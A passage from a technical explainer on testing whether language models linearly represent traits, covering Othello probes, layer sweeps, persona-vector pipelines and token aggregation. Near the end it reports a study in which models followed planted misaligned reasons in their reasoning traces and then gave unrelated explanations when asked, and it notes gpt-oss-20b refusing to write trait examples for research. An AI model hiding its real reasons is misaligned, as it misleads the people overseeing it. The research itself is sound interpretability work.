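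Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes misclassified at least 20.4 per cent of the squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. The paper reports a 47 per cent error rate for always answering "empty", so about that share of the squares was occupied. A probe that identified every occupied square but picked its colour at random would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time. The linear probes were therefore probably detecting which squares were occupied but very little about their colour.

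Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent at layer 7. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) ran linear probes on the same model but, as described earlier, labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" otherwise. With these labels, the probes' error rate fell from 9.1 per cent in the earliest activations to 0.4 per cent at the best layer. Moving the activations along the new directions also changed the model's predicted moves as expected.

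The original failure follows the exclusive-or pattern. Black moves on odd-numbered turns, so a black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even ones. Across all turns, black discs lie on one side of the model's "mine"/"yours" direction half the time and on the other side half the time. White discs do the reverse, so the two group means nearly coincide. On odd turns alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe for colour should have worked.

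The linear null result was correct for the labels that Li and colleagues used. It showed only that colour needed a nonlinear representation when they pooled the turns, not that the board did. Similarly, a model tested for sycophancy might have a direction for "the answer takes the user's side" and none for "the answer takes the conservative side", or the reverse.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object that probes may pick up spurious correlations and do not show how the information is arranged as a whole. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, aligned the models' activations with a linear map, and compared them directly, finding that the representations were very similar. This supports the view that such models learn the layout of the board, but it does not show which labels a linear probe can read.

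### A feature hidden on another feature's axis

In Othello, the linear probe worked once it was given a better label. In a puzzle set by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, linear probes failed on an ordinary label. A small network classified short texts by eight yes-or-no features, including whether the text mentioned food, mentioned a country or contained a question, and was more than 95 per cent accurate on each. The task was to find the one feature that a 64-dimensional hidden layer did not represent linearly.

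One solver trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe for every feature. For seven of the eight features, both probes had an AUROC of about 0.995 or higher. For "mentions a country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the nonlinear one 0.987. A quadratic probe on eight principal components reached 0.973, and its coefficients mainly picked out one axis, close to the one the network used for food. Texts about food lay on the positive side of that axis and other texts on the negative side. Texts that mentioned a country lay near zero, and the rest lay further out on either side. The square of a text's position on the food axis predicted the country label with an AUROC of 0.976.

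Food and country were almost perfectly independent in the data, so the country texts and the others had about the same mean on this axis but different spreads. The solver also trained a new network with a penalty whenever a linear classifier could read the country feature from two dimensions set aside for it. Linear AUROC was 0.52 and nonlinear AUROC was 0.97, and the network still classified countries with 95 per cent accuracy. Training pressure can hide a feature from linear probes without removing it. Both networks are tiny and artificial, and they provide no estimate of how often a large language model stores a trait this way. The solver also had the advantage of knowing that the feature was present, because the network answered correctly.

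### How much to conclude from a failure

Some researchers use a stronger test and draw a stronger conclusion than "not linearly readable". Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, cut an image classifier at the layer of interest and copy everything after the cut. They give the copy a yes-or-no output and train it, starting from the network's own weights, to detect a concept. If the copy cannot learn to do so, they call the concept forgotten relative to the capacity of the given network, though not necessarily in a universal sense. They argue that a network cannot use information that its remaining layers lack the structure to extract.

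An advantage of this standard is that it bases the probe's power on the model's remaining layers. But a copy of those layers may fail because training did not find suitable weights, even though they exist. At layer 10 of a model the size of Llama 2 7B, the copy would contain 22 layers and more than four billion weights, far more than a researcher can train reliably on 200 texts. After the last layer, only a rescaling and one linear map remain, so the test is little more than a linear probe. The remaining layers can also draw on every earlier token, so a null result from a single token's activations does not meet the standard.

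Pimentel and colleagues hold the narrower view that differences between linear probes show how accessible information is, not whether it is present. This is the only conclusion that the mathematics supports when the only evidence is a failed linear test. The dispute is about what a nonlinear probe can add.

The main objection to nonlinear probes is that a powerful probe may compute the trait on its own. In the political example, the model represents the user's side and the answer's side, and the probe multiplies them, so its success doesn't show that the model compares the two. Hewitt and Liang raised the general problem in 2019 by asking whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes a structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because the two don't differ in terms of mutual information, and the best probe gives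 the tightest lower bound on it. But they concede that a perfect probe would give insight into the language but not the model, so they urge researchers to study how easily a probe can extract the information.

The objection weakens a nonlinear probe's successes much more than its failures. If a probe that can compute the trait itself still finds nothing, its failure rules out more than a linear probe's would, provided it had enough data. Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how hard that condition is to meet. They trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. Yet BERT's activations identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information as its fixed vector,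 and the BERT probe missed some of it. The same happened in five other languages, although the gap was negligible in one of them.

Random-label tasks are one way to check how much a probe can memorise, but the Othello study contains a more direct answer to the objection. Li and colleagues also trained their nonlinear probes on an untrained network, where the error rate never fell below 25.4 per cent. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, even a randomly initialised transformer almost surely preserves its whole input, so the untrained activations should have contained the same information about the board. If the probes had been computing the board state themselves, they should have done about as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, where the error rate fell to 1.7 per cent. The difference must therefore come mostly from what the model learned to compute.

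## Repeating the test at other layers

After a null result at one layer, researchers usually test the other layers before trying a more powerful probe. In a layer sweep, they repeat the same test at every layer and plot the score against depth. This is worth doing because the result can change from one layer to the next. In Llama 2, for example, refusal appeared at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

A sweep takes little extra compute, because running a text through the model already computes every layer. In the hypothetical test, the researcher runs each of the 200 texts once and saves the activation at the chosen token after each of the 32 layers. With 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, the saved activations take up about 52 megabytes. She then divides the 100 pairs into three parts, for example 60 for fitting, 20 for choosing a layer and 20 for the final test, and uses the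 same split at every layer. At each layer she fits a new probe on the first part and calculates its AUROC on the second. She picks the layer with the highest AUROC and tests its probe once on the third part.

The researcher needs the third part because the highest of 32 noisy scores is partly luck. If the trait makes no difference to the activations, AUROC with 20 texts in each group has a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the scores at the 32 layers were also independent, the highest would average about 0.69. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but she needs new texts to find out how much of the peak is real. A significance test must also correct for the number of layers she tried.

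She fits a new probe at each layer because the trait's direction changes with depth. Henry looked at traits whose separation peaks at two depths in the same model and compared the directions at those peaks. Their average cosine ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the trait, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A probe fitted at one peak could therefore fail at the other, even if each layer has a good direction of its own.

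### A sweep over 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent sweeps in *From Stories to Features*. They defined 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as truthful disagreement and sycophantic agreement under pressure from a user. For each pair, two language models wrote 1,000 stories per side, with characters and situations matched across the sides. The researchers ran the stories through Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b and averaged each story's activations over all tokens after the first 50. Each concept's direction was the difference between the two sides' means.

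With 128 stories per side, the median AUROC on held-out stories was highest at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen, layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 22 of 42 in gemma. At these layers it was between 0.985 and 0.997. The researchers chose each layer using the same score they report, which can inflate the score, but the effect should be small because each score is a median over 1,036 concepts.

They also checked whether different stories lead to the same direction. With only 8 stories per side, the median AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93, but the cosine similarity between two directions from independent samples was only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose to 0.91 to 0.93. When they split the full set into two halves of 500 stories per side, it was 0.994 to 0.995.

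These figures follow a simple rule. With $n$ independent texts in each group, chance adds about $(\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma^{+} + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma^{-})/n$ to the squared length of the estimated direction. Two independent estimates should therefore have a cosine of about

$$\cos \approx \frac{n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}}{1 + n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}}$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio defined earlier. The cosines for 8 stories imply an SNR of 0.08 to 0.11, which predicts 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, as observed. For 500 stories it predicts only about 0.98. The observed value is higher because Scherbakov and colleagues kept matched stories together in the halves, so that much of what the two stories shared cancelled out.

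Split halves can also help interpret a null result. If the two halves of a contrast set give similar directions at a layer where held-out AUROC is close to chance, the group means probably differ, but only slightly compared with the spread along that direction. More texts, or an extraction method that takes the spread into account, might separate the groups. If the halves give unrelated directions, the sample is too small to show whether the means differ.

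### From single words to the text so far

In the first layers, a token's activation mostly reflects the token itself. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-8B on 3.3 million story tokens. They gave each word a polarity based on which side of the contrast it was typical of, then correlated the polarities with the activations' positions along the concept's direction. The correlation with the current word fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output. The correlation with the preceding words levelled off around layer 12 and was 0.44 at layer 22. The correlation with later words rose from about zero to 0.14 at layer 22 and 0.21 at layer 32.

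A trait that depends on a whole sentence may be unreadable in early layers because attention has not yet moved information from the rest of the sentence to the token the researcher reads. The type of token matters too. From layer 7 onwards, punctuation had the highest signal-to-noise ratio, followed by function words such as "the" and then content words. Before the first layer, the order was reversed.

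If particular words reveal the trait, it can be readable in the earliest layers. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) could read toxicity from early layers of both models they tested. In one model, much of the signal came from two first-layer features that respond to insults and slurs. Averaging early activations over a long text has a similar effect, because the average is close to a word count. Scherbakov and colleagues found that word and phrase counts alone separated their English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986. So high separability in an early layer may show only that the two groups of texts use different vocabulary.

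To find out why middle layers do well, they split the direction at layer $\ell$ into the contributions of the earlier layers:

$$v_\ell = \Delta e + \sum_{b<\ell} (a_b + m_b)$$

Here $\Delta e$ is the difference between the two groups' average starting vectors, and $a_b$ and $m_b$ are the differences between the groups in average attention output and average MLP output at layer $b$. For the typical concept in Qwen, the MLPs in layers 9 to 18 subtract from the direction found at the end of the model, and from layer 19 they add to it. The change comes at layer 15 in Llama and layer 23 in gemma. When probes were judged token by token, the best layers were 23 in Qwen, 15 in Llama and 24 in gemma, all within four layers of the change.

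This agreement across three models suggests a connection, but the change of sign alone doesn't explain why the groups become easier to separate. At layer 10 of Qwen, the MLP weakened the contrast and the situation shared by both stories by almost the same proportion, so their ratio barely changed. Two other measurements offer a better explanation. At layer 19, attention strengthened the contrast more than the shared situation (0.176 against 0.105). And when the researchers slightly changed the input of the layer-10 MLP, its output counteracted the change more strongly along random directions than along concept directions. Both effects should make the concept stand out more from the rest of the activation. However, the researchers did not remove these components to test whether separability would fall.

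A trait that was readable at earlier layers can become harder to read towards the end of the model. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so later layers can hide the trait only by cancelling it or by adding so much else that it no longer stands out. The last layers prepare the prediction of the next token, and the trait may matter little to that prediction. The loss is usually modest. For 17 concepts in 28 models, Henry reports that the separation at the last layer was on average 0.848 times the separation at the final peak, a loss of about 15 per cent.

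The advantage of the middle layers also depends on how much text the researcher uses. Scherbakov and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.95 only at layers 18 to 27 of Qwen when they used the first 64 tokens of a story, but at every layer from 1 to 36 when they used 128. A researcher who tests only short texts could therefore miss a trait at layers where longer texts would reveal it.

### Dips between peaks

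Separability can peak at more than one layer. Henry measured it for seven concepts across the layers of 35 models, using 250 pairs of texts per concept and the activations at the last token. The score is the distance between the group means divided by the spread within the groups. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, separation by temporal order peaks at layer 4 and again at layer 12. A researcher who tested only one layer could choose one between two such peaks, where separation is weaker.

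Whether she would get a null result at a layer in a dip depends partly on how strong the trait is. Henry's largest reported dips, in the Qwen 2.5 family, are 26 to 36 per cent deep. A strong trait would still be readable after losing a third of its separation, but a weak one might become undetectable with 200 texts. His average of 2.20 peaks or regions per concept and model includes much smaller dips, because his detector accepts peaks that stand out by as little as 0.5 per cent of the maximum. The score is also only a rough guide to linear separability, so a held-out probe's curve could dip at other layers or not at all.

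Palit and colleagues report what looks like a more dramatic dip. They studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, using 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts for each concept. For reasoning, the positive texts were questions that require combining several facts, and the negative texts were questions that require recalling one. At each layer, they took the difference between the two groups' mean activations as the direction and projected the last token's activation onto it to get a score. The average score of the reasoning questions, measured relative to layer 0, fell below zero between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. They suggest that combining facts may temporarily push the activations towards factual recall.

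Reasoning may still have been readable at those layers despite this dip, because the curve follows only the positive group and separability depends on the distance between the groups. If both groups' scores fall by the same amount, a probe with a new threshold separates them as well as before. The sign of the score is also a poor guide to separability. In a later experiment at layer 15, the prompts had an average score of −21.44, although the probe's validation accuracy at that layer was 87.6 per cent. Henry's curves are better evidence that separation can dip, because they compare the two groups.

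His study also gives a reason to repeat the sweep in every new model. In the first version, Henry, an independent researcher, reported that concepts peak in a similar order across models. The rank correlation with the common order was positive in all 26 models, with a median of 0.473. When he repeated the analysis on 29 models for the second version, the median was 0.05, and he withdrew the claim. That median would have been 0.43 if he had used the tallest peak of each curve instead of the region his detector ranks highest. The best layer for a trait in one model is therefore weak evidence about where to look in another.

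### Middle layers or late ones

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, found large differences in persona representations only in the final third of the layers. They tested 14 personas, including personality traits such as agreeableness, ethical positions such as utilitarianism, and political views. Each dataset had 300 short statements that fit the persona and 300 that did not. The researchers used the activations at the last token in three instruction-tuned models with 32 layers each. The two groups of statements separated most strongly along the principal components in the last layers, and most clearly in the last layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct.

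| Study | Models | Tokens read | Measure | Where it is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherbakov and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, gemma-2-9b | Average over a story | Held-out AUROC | Layers 22 of 36, 14 of 32 and 22 of 42 |
| Henry | GPT-2-XL | Last token | Distance between means relative to spread | Layers 13 to 25 of 48 for six concepts, layer 45 for credibility |
| Palit and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Last token | Steepest rise in the positive group's score | Layers 14, 15, 21 and 22 of 26 |
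| Cintas and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Granite-7B, Mistral-7B | Last token | Separation along principal components | Final third of 32 layers |

The choice of model is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. Llama3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related and both have 32 layers, yet one study finds the clearest separation at the last layer and the other at layer 14. Reading only the last token doesn't fully explain it either, because Henry did the same and found most of his peaks near the middle of the model. It may contribute, though, since a short statement gives the model much less text than a story of several hundred words.

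The concepts and texts differ too. In GPT-2-XL, negation peaked at layer 13 and credibility at layer 45, even though both were tested with the same measure on the same kind of token. Personas may be among the traits that peak late. Cintas and colleagues also point out that a statement can fail to fit a persona without expressing the opposite one. Their second group is therefore more varied than a set of stories about one named opposite, which could make the separation harder to see.

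Most of the difference probably comes from the measure used. As the earlier example with 4,096 axes showed, groups can be separable along a trait's axis well before the trait is large enough to appear among the first principal components. If the gap between the means grows steadily from layer to layer, a well-trained probe will separate the groups in the middle of the model, but the chart will show them as separate only near the end.

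Palit and colleagues found such a gap between measures for toxicity, using the same models, texts and tokens for both. In Gemma-2-2B, toxicity was linearly readable from early layers, but the average score of the toxic texts rose most steeply at layer 22. The researchers argue that the steepest rise marks the layer where the model is building the concept, while accuracy can stay high just because the residual stream carries the information forward. But they don't adjust their score for the size of the activations. If the activations grow with depth, the steepest rise may come late even when separability has stopped improving.

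Testing probes on held-out data at every layer of the persona models would help explain the late result. If the probes succeed at layer 14, the late result reflects what principal components capture. If they fail at layer 14 but succeed at layer 28, these personas become readable later than most of Scherbakov and colleagues' concepts.

### Small models and flat curves

Sometimes the score hardly changes with depth. Palit and colleagues repeated their tests on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and the accuracy curves for sentiment and truthfulness were nearly flat. The table gives the validation accuracy in both models at the layer the researchers selected for each concept.

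| Concept | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.0% (layer 22) | 90.9% (layer 14) |
| Sentiment | 80.1% (layer 21) | 63.0% (layer 15) |
| Reasoning | 87.6% (layer 15) | 76.5% (layer 9) |
| Truthfulness | 88.2% (layer 14) | 55.2% (layer 1) |

They attribute the low scores for sentiment and truthfulness to weaker encoding in Llama, which has about a billion parameters. The truthfulness statements and their labels can't be the whole problem, because the same kind of probe classified the statements with 88.2 per cent accuracy in Gemma. The procedure also worked in Llama for toxicity, which it detected about as well as in Gemma. So it is plausible that Llama has no good linear representation of truthfulness at the last token of these statements.

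Even so, with 2,000 texts in the validation set, 55.2 per cent accuracy is more than four standard errors above chance. The groups therefore differ slightly, although the difference could come from wording. Even a nearly flat curve has a steepest rise somewhere, so the selection of layer 1 means little here.

The comparison also does not show that size is the cause, because the two models come from different companies and differ in training data and depth as well as in size. To isolate size, a researcher would need to compare models from one family trained on the same data. The comparison would have to use held-out scores, because small fitting sets separate more easily in a wider model.

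Even if size is the cause, a small model may lack a linear representation of a trait for different reasons. It may not have learned the relevant facts. A model that has never learned the capital of Japan has no basis for representing "The capital of Japan is Osaka" as false. Or it may have learned the fact but represent the statement's truth nonlinearly or at another token. The researcher can distinguish these cases by prompting the model to classify the statements as true or false. If its answers are reliably correct and yet no layer separates the statements, she should suspect the label, the tokens or the probe before concluding that the model doesn't represent truth.

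If the sweep had enough texts, a flat curve near chance rules out the possibility that she merely picked the wrong layer. But the 32 null results aren't independent, because every test uses the same texts, labels, tokens and extraction method, and a mistake in any of them can flatten the whole curve. This happened in the Othello study, where linear probes for the colour of the discs did poorly at every layer until researchers changed the labels.

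The probe's result at the last layer is also a check on the experiment. After that layer, the model rescales the activation and applies a linear map to get a score for each possible next token. If these scores differ on average between the two groups, the rescaled activations must also have different means, so a linear probe on them should do better than a constant prediction, given enough texts. If the model's next-token predictions clearly differ between the groups but the probe does no better than a constant prediction, the researcher should look for an error in her procedure or collect more texts.

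## Changing the text and the tokens that are read

If the score stays near chance at all 32 layers, the researcher can change the texts she ran or the tokens she read, which were the same in every test. New texts take more work, because she has to produce them and check that they show the trait. Reading other tokens takes almost no work if she has saved their activations.

### The persona vectors pipeline

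Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to produce the texts. The researcher supplies a trait and a plain-language description of it. The pipeline has the model answer questions with and without the trait, and the difference between the two sets of activations is the trait's persona vector. Anthropic tested the method mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in two open models with seven and eight billion parameters.

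In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) begin with ten system prompts, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. Five encourage the trait and five encourage its opposite. For sycophancy, the first five instruct the model to agree with users even when that makes its answers less accurate, and the other five instruct it to be candid. The model then answers the same 20 questions under every prompt. With one answer per question under each prompt, that gives 100 answers for the trait and 100 for its opposite.

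Some of these answers won't follow the instruction, so a language model judge, here GPT-4.1-mini, grades each one from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Wu and Henriksson keep answers that score at least 50 on both. In its version of the pipeline, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) requires a trait score of 50 or more for answers to encouraging prompts and 50 or less for answers to discouraging prompts.

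The surviving answers go through the model once more, this time to record activations at every layer. *Anatomy of Post-Training* feeds in the whole conversation but averages over the answer's tokens only. If $R_x$ is the set of tokens in answer $x$, the two final steps at layer $\ell$ are

$$\bar h_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{|R_x|}\sum_{i \in R_x} h_{\ell,i}(x), \qquad v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} \bar h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} \bar h_\ell(x)$$

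where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the answers with and without the trait. The persona vector is therefore the difference between the group means, with one averaged activation per answer.

The researcher also needs held-out answers to use the pipeline as a separability test. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 20 questions to extract the vector and 20 different ones to evaluate it. She should hold out some of the system prompts too. Attention can carry information from the system prompt into the activations on the answer's tokens, so if the same ten prompts are used to train and test a probe, it can succeed by detecting the instruction, even when the answers hardly differ.

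A null result from this pipeline is more likely to come from a bug or a shortage of answers than from a missing representation. As long as the opposed instructions are in the context, the two groups differ in their input as well as in their answers, and a probe should pick up at least the instruction at some layer. Removing the system prompts before the second pass makes the test harder and a null result more informative, because any separation must then come from the answers.

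The pipeline also relies on the model following instructions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* studies base models, which have not been trained as assistants, so it replaces the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex. The model then continues a text about what Alex does in a given situation.

### When the answers do not show the trait

The judge matters because a group's label describes what the researcher asked for, and the model may have done something else. Suppose a share $q$ of the answers in the first group shows the trait, and a share $r$ in the second. Suppose also that some direction separates answers that really show the trait from answers that don't with an AUROC of $A$. If nothing else distinguishes the groups, the AUROC between them along that direction is

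$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (q - r)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A direction with a d′ of 2 has an $A$ of 0.92. If the model follows the encouraging prompts only a fifth of the time and never shows the trait otherwise, the AUROC between the groups is 0.58. With 20 held-out texts in each group, that is less than one standard deviation above chance, so the researcher would record a null result even though her direction detects the trait well.

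Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran the pipeline on 53 traits in two open models and met an extreme case in one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It refused to produce examples whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so the group of texts meant to show the trait was empty and the subtraction could not be done. They then took an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and added it to the original's activations. This brought out the trait, although refusals still appeared in the model's reasoning before its answer. The original model could evidently respond to such a direction, so its refusal to write the texts was not evidence that it lacked one.

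The second group can also fail, because a prompt that discourages a natural trait may not remove it. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if the model expresses it strongly without encouragement, scoring at least 70 out of 100 on average, and steering hardly raises the score. All nine of their traits for models that carry out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. If 95 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second show the trait, the direction with an $A$ of 0.92 gives an AUROC of only 0.56.

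Filtering by judge score brings $q$ close to 1 and $r$ close to 0 but shrinks the sample. The choice of cut-off also matters. *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps encouraged answers that score above 50 and discouraged ones that score below 50, which would admit a pair with scores of 51 and 49. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which maps 240 traits, instead keeps a trait only if at least ten pairs differ by 50 points or more. A researcher who reports a null result should give the distribution of scores for both groups, because without it readers can't tell whether the trait was present to be found.

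### Labels that do not match the model's distinctions

Even when the judge confirms that every answer fits the researcher's description, the groups may overlap because the model's activations vary along a different distinction. For example, Anthropic describes sycophancy as insincere flattery, whereas Sharma and colleagues mean favouring a user's beliefs over the truth. An answer can do either without the other.

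The formula above also covers this case if $q$ and $r$ now stand for the shares of each group that fall on one side of the model's distinction. Suppose the researcher sorts answers by flattery, but the model has a direction for endorsing false beliefs, with an $A$ of 0.92. If 60 per cent of the flattering answers and 40 per cent of the others endorse a false belief, the AUROC is again 0.58. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 if the two shares are equal, as in the Othello study, where half of the black discs and half of the white ones were "mine".

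A mismatch can also come from the judge. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They used labels from GPT-4o and acknowledge that the probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" instead of a broader one. They discarded texts with middling scores (4 to 7 out of 10) and texts that GPT-4o could not label confidently. The probes did worse on datasets where the concept was ambiguous and human annotators agreed less.

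The sycophancy direction also seems to respond to more than sycophancy. Anthropic used this persona vector to search a large collection of real conversations and noticed that some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated it. The direction may track playing along with a user more closely than it tracks flattery, but a handful of examples isn't enough to establish this.

Relabelling takes little extra work because the activations stay the same. The researcher can have the judge grade each answer separately for praise, agreement and endorsing a falsehood, and then test each set of labels. If the activations separate under one of these sets, her null result was due to how she had defined the trait.

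### The same trait under different personas

Most researchers extract a trait's direction while the model plays its default role of helpful assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* repeats the extraction after prompting the model to adopt other personas. The directions for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially between personas. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and were associated with differences in how well probes worked. A probe fitted on the assistant's answers can therefore fail on answers in another role, even though a probe fitted in that role would succeed.

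Mixing personas in one contrast set weakens the signal but does not necessarily destroy it. Suppose the trait has $k$ mutually perpendicular directions of equal length, one per persona, and each persona contributes equally to both groups. The difference between the pooled means is the average of the $k$ directions, and a text's shift along it is $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its shift along its own persona's direction. If the spread is the same in every direction, a d′ of 3 drops to 2.1 with two personas and to 1.5 with four. The shift would vanish only if the directions cancelled, as they would with two personas whose directions were opposite.

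Some representations are shared across personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trains linear probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model will choose, and finds a direction that tracks the model's preferences as they shift from prompt to prompt. This is compatible with other directions changing with the persona, because "preferred by whoever the model is playing" is a relative label, like "mine" in Othello, and its direction may stay the same while the preferences change. Assertiveness may have no direction that is shared in this way, so a null result is evidence only about the persona in which the researcher collected her texts.

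### Answer letters

With multiple-choice questions, the researcher writes the answer, so she doesn't need to get the model to show the trait. But in Panickssery and colleagues' charts, the activations at the answer letter always separated into A and B, and this separation can hide a trait or be mistaken for one.

Let $\delta$ be the average difference between the activations at A and at B, and let $p$ be the share of questions in which A is the answer that shows the trait. If the two effects simply add up, the difference between the group means is

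$$\mu = \mu_{\text{trait}} + (2p - 1)\,\delta$$

When exactly half of the trait's answers are A, the letter cancels out of the difference between the group means. If a coin toss decides the order of the answers for each of the refusal set's 408 questions, about 5 per cent of $\delta$ typically remains. If 70 per cent of the trait's answers are A, 40 per cent of $\delta$ remains, and a probe that uses only the letter classifies 70 per cent of the prompts correctly. An unbalanced set can therefore make the groups separable even when the trait has no effect on the activations.

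With a balanced set, the risk is that a chart gives a false null result. The letter adds a lot of variation to both groups, which can take up the first principal component and hide the trait. Subtracting each letter's average activation before drawing the chart removes this variation. A held-out probe doesn't require this step if it has enough texts.

The letters probably also explain part of the delay before behaviours became visible in the Llama 2 charts. The starting vector at the letter's token identifies only whether the letter is A or B. Whether A means refusing depends on the wording of option A earlier in the prompt, so attention has to bring in that wording and the model has to combine it with the letter. Until that happens, a balanced set must give a null result at this token.

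Choosing a sycophantic option may also involve different activations from writing a sycophantic answer. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice sycophancy questions, the effect did not carry over to open-ended answers. A steering direction derived from the same questions did affect open-ended answers, so the two formats have something in common, but a null result in one is weak evidence about the other.

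### Which token to read

Activations at the last token of the prompt show the model's state just before it begins to answer. Anthropic reports that persona vectors are already active at this token and predict how the model will respond, so it is a good place to look for a disposition. These activations can't be used to compare two answers to the same prompt, because they are identical for both, and they can't reveal a trait that develops only during the answer.

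To study the answer itself, researchers can read its last token. This assumes that attention has gathered a summary of the answer there, which is doubtful because the model is trained to predict the next token, and predicting what follows the final full stop may require little of the earlier text. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compares token choices for probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. Reading the last answer token worked about as well as averaging over the answer on texts similar to those used to fit the probes, but averaging held up better on less similar texts. A random answer token was about as robust as the last one.

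Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which adds another stretch of text that a test could read. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted misaligned reasons into these chains, for example to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. The models mostly complied. When the researchers asked about the omission, the models acknowledged an extreme reason less than a tenth of the time and usually gave an unrelated explanation. Directions for sycophancy and deception were strongly active during these made-up explanations. A test that reads only the original list could miss a trait that appears in the explanation.

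A researcher can score all $n$ tokens along a direction $w$, with $s_i = w \cdot h_i$, and combine the scores instead of picking one token. The table lists combination rules that McKenzie and colleagues compared.

| Rule | Score for the text | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | Whatever attention has gathered by the end | A trait that never reached that token or has faded there |
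| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | A weak signal on many tokens | A strong signal on a few tokens |
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | A strong signal on a few tokens | A weak signal on many tokens |
| Softmax | $\sum_i a_i s_i$ with $a_i \propto e^{s_i/\phi}$ | Signals between these extremes | Depends on a good choice of $\phi$ |
| Attention | $\sum_i a_i s_i$ with $a_i \propto e^{q \cdot h_i}$ | A signal on tokens that the probe can learn to find | Needs more texts, because $q$ is a second set of weights |

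The weights $a_i$ add up to 1. In the softmax rule, a very large $\phi$ gives every token the same weight, so the result is the mean, and a $\phi$ close to zero puts all the weight on the token with the highest score. The attention rule uses separate vectors for which tokens to read ($q$) and what to look for in them ($w$), so it has 8,192 adjustable weights in a model of width 4,096.

### A trait on four tokens out of 200

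Averaging over tokens can hide a trait almost completely. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the trait affects only four, perhaps the words "what a brilliant question". The trait shifts the score on each of those four by three standard deviations (a d′ of 3), and the other 196 have the same scores in both groups.

The shift in the average is 4 × 3/200 = 0.06 standard deviations of a single token's score. How much that is worth depends on the noise. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging shrinks its standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07, and d′ is 0.85. If all tokens of a text share the same noise, averaging does not shrink it at all, and d′ is 0.06. In general, with $k$ affected tokens out of $n$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the noise on any two tokens of a text,

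$$d'_{\text{mean}} = \frac{(k/n)\,d'}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}}$$

Even a correlation of 0.01 lowers d′ from 0.85 to 0.49. In practice there will always be some correlation, because the tokens of one answer share its topic, style and author.

Taking the maximum works much better here, because the four tokens only have to stand out from the rest. But it works worse than the mean if the trait is spread thinly over the whole answer. The next table gives the AUROC for both situations, assuming that the noise is normally distributed and the researcher knows the right direction.

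| Rule | 4 tokens with d′ = 3, independent noise | 4 tokens with d′ = 3, shared noise | All 200 tokens with d′ = 0.2, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Maximum | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| One token at random | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

A researcher who averages activations over each answer, as the persona vectors pipeline does, could thus get an AUROC of 0.52 for a trait that is easy to detect at the right tokens. Taking the maximum along the same direction afterwards may not fix this. If she estimated the direction from averaged activations, the averaging reduced the trait's signal to a fiftieth of its strength, and with 200 texts the direction may be mostly noise.

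### Comparisons on real data

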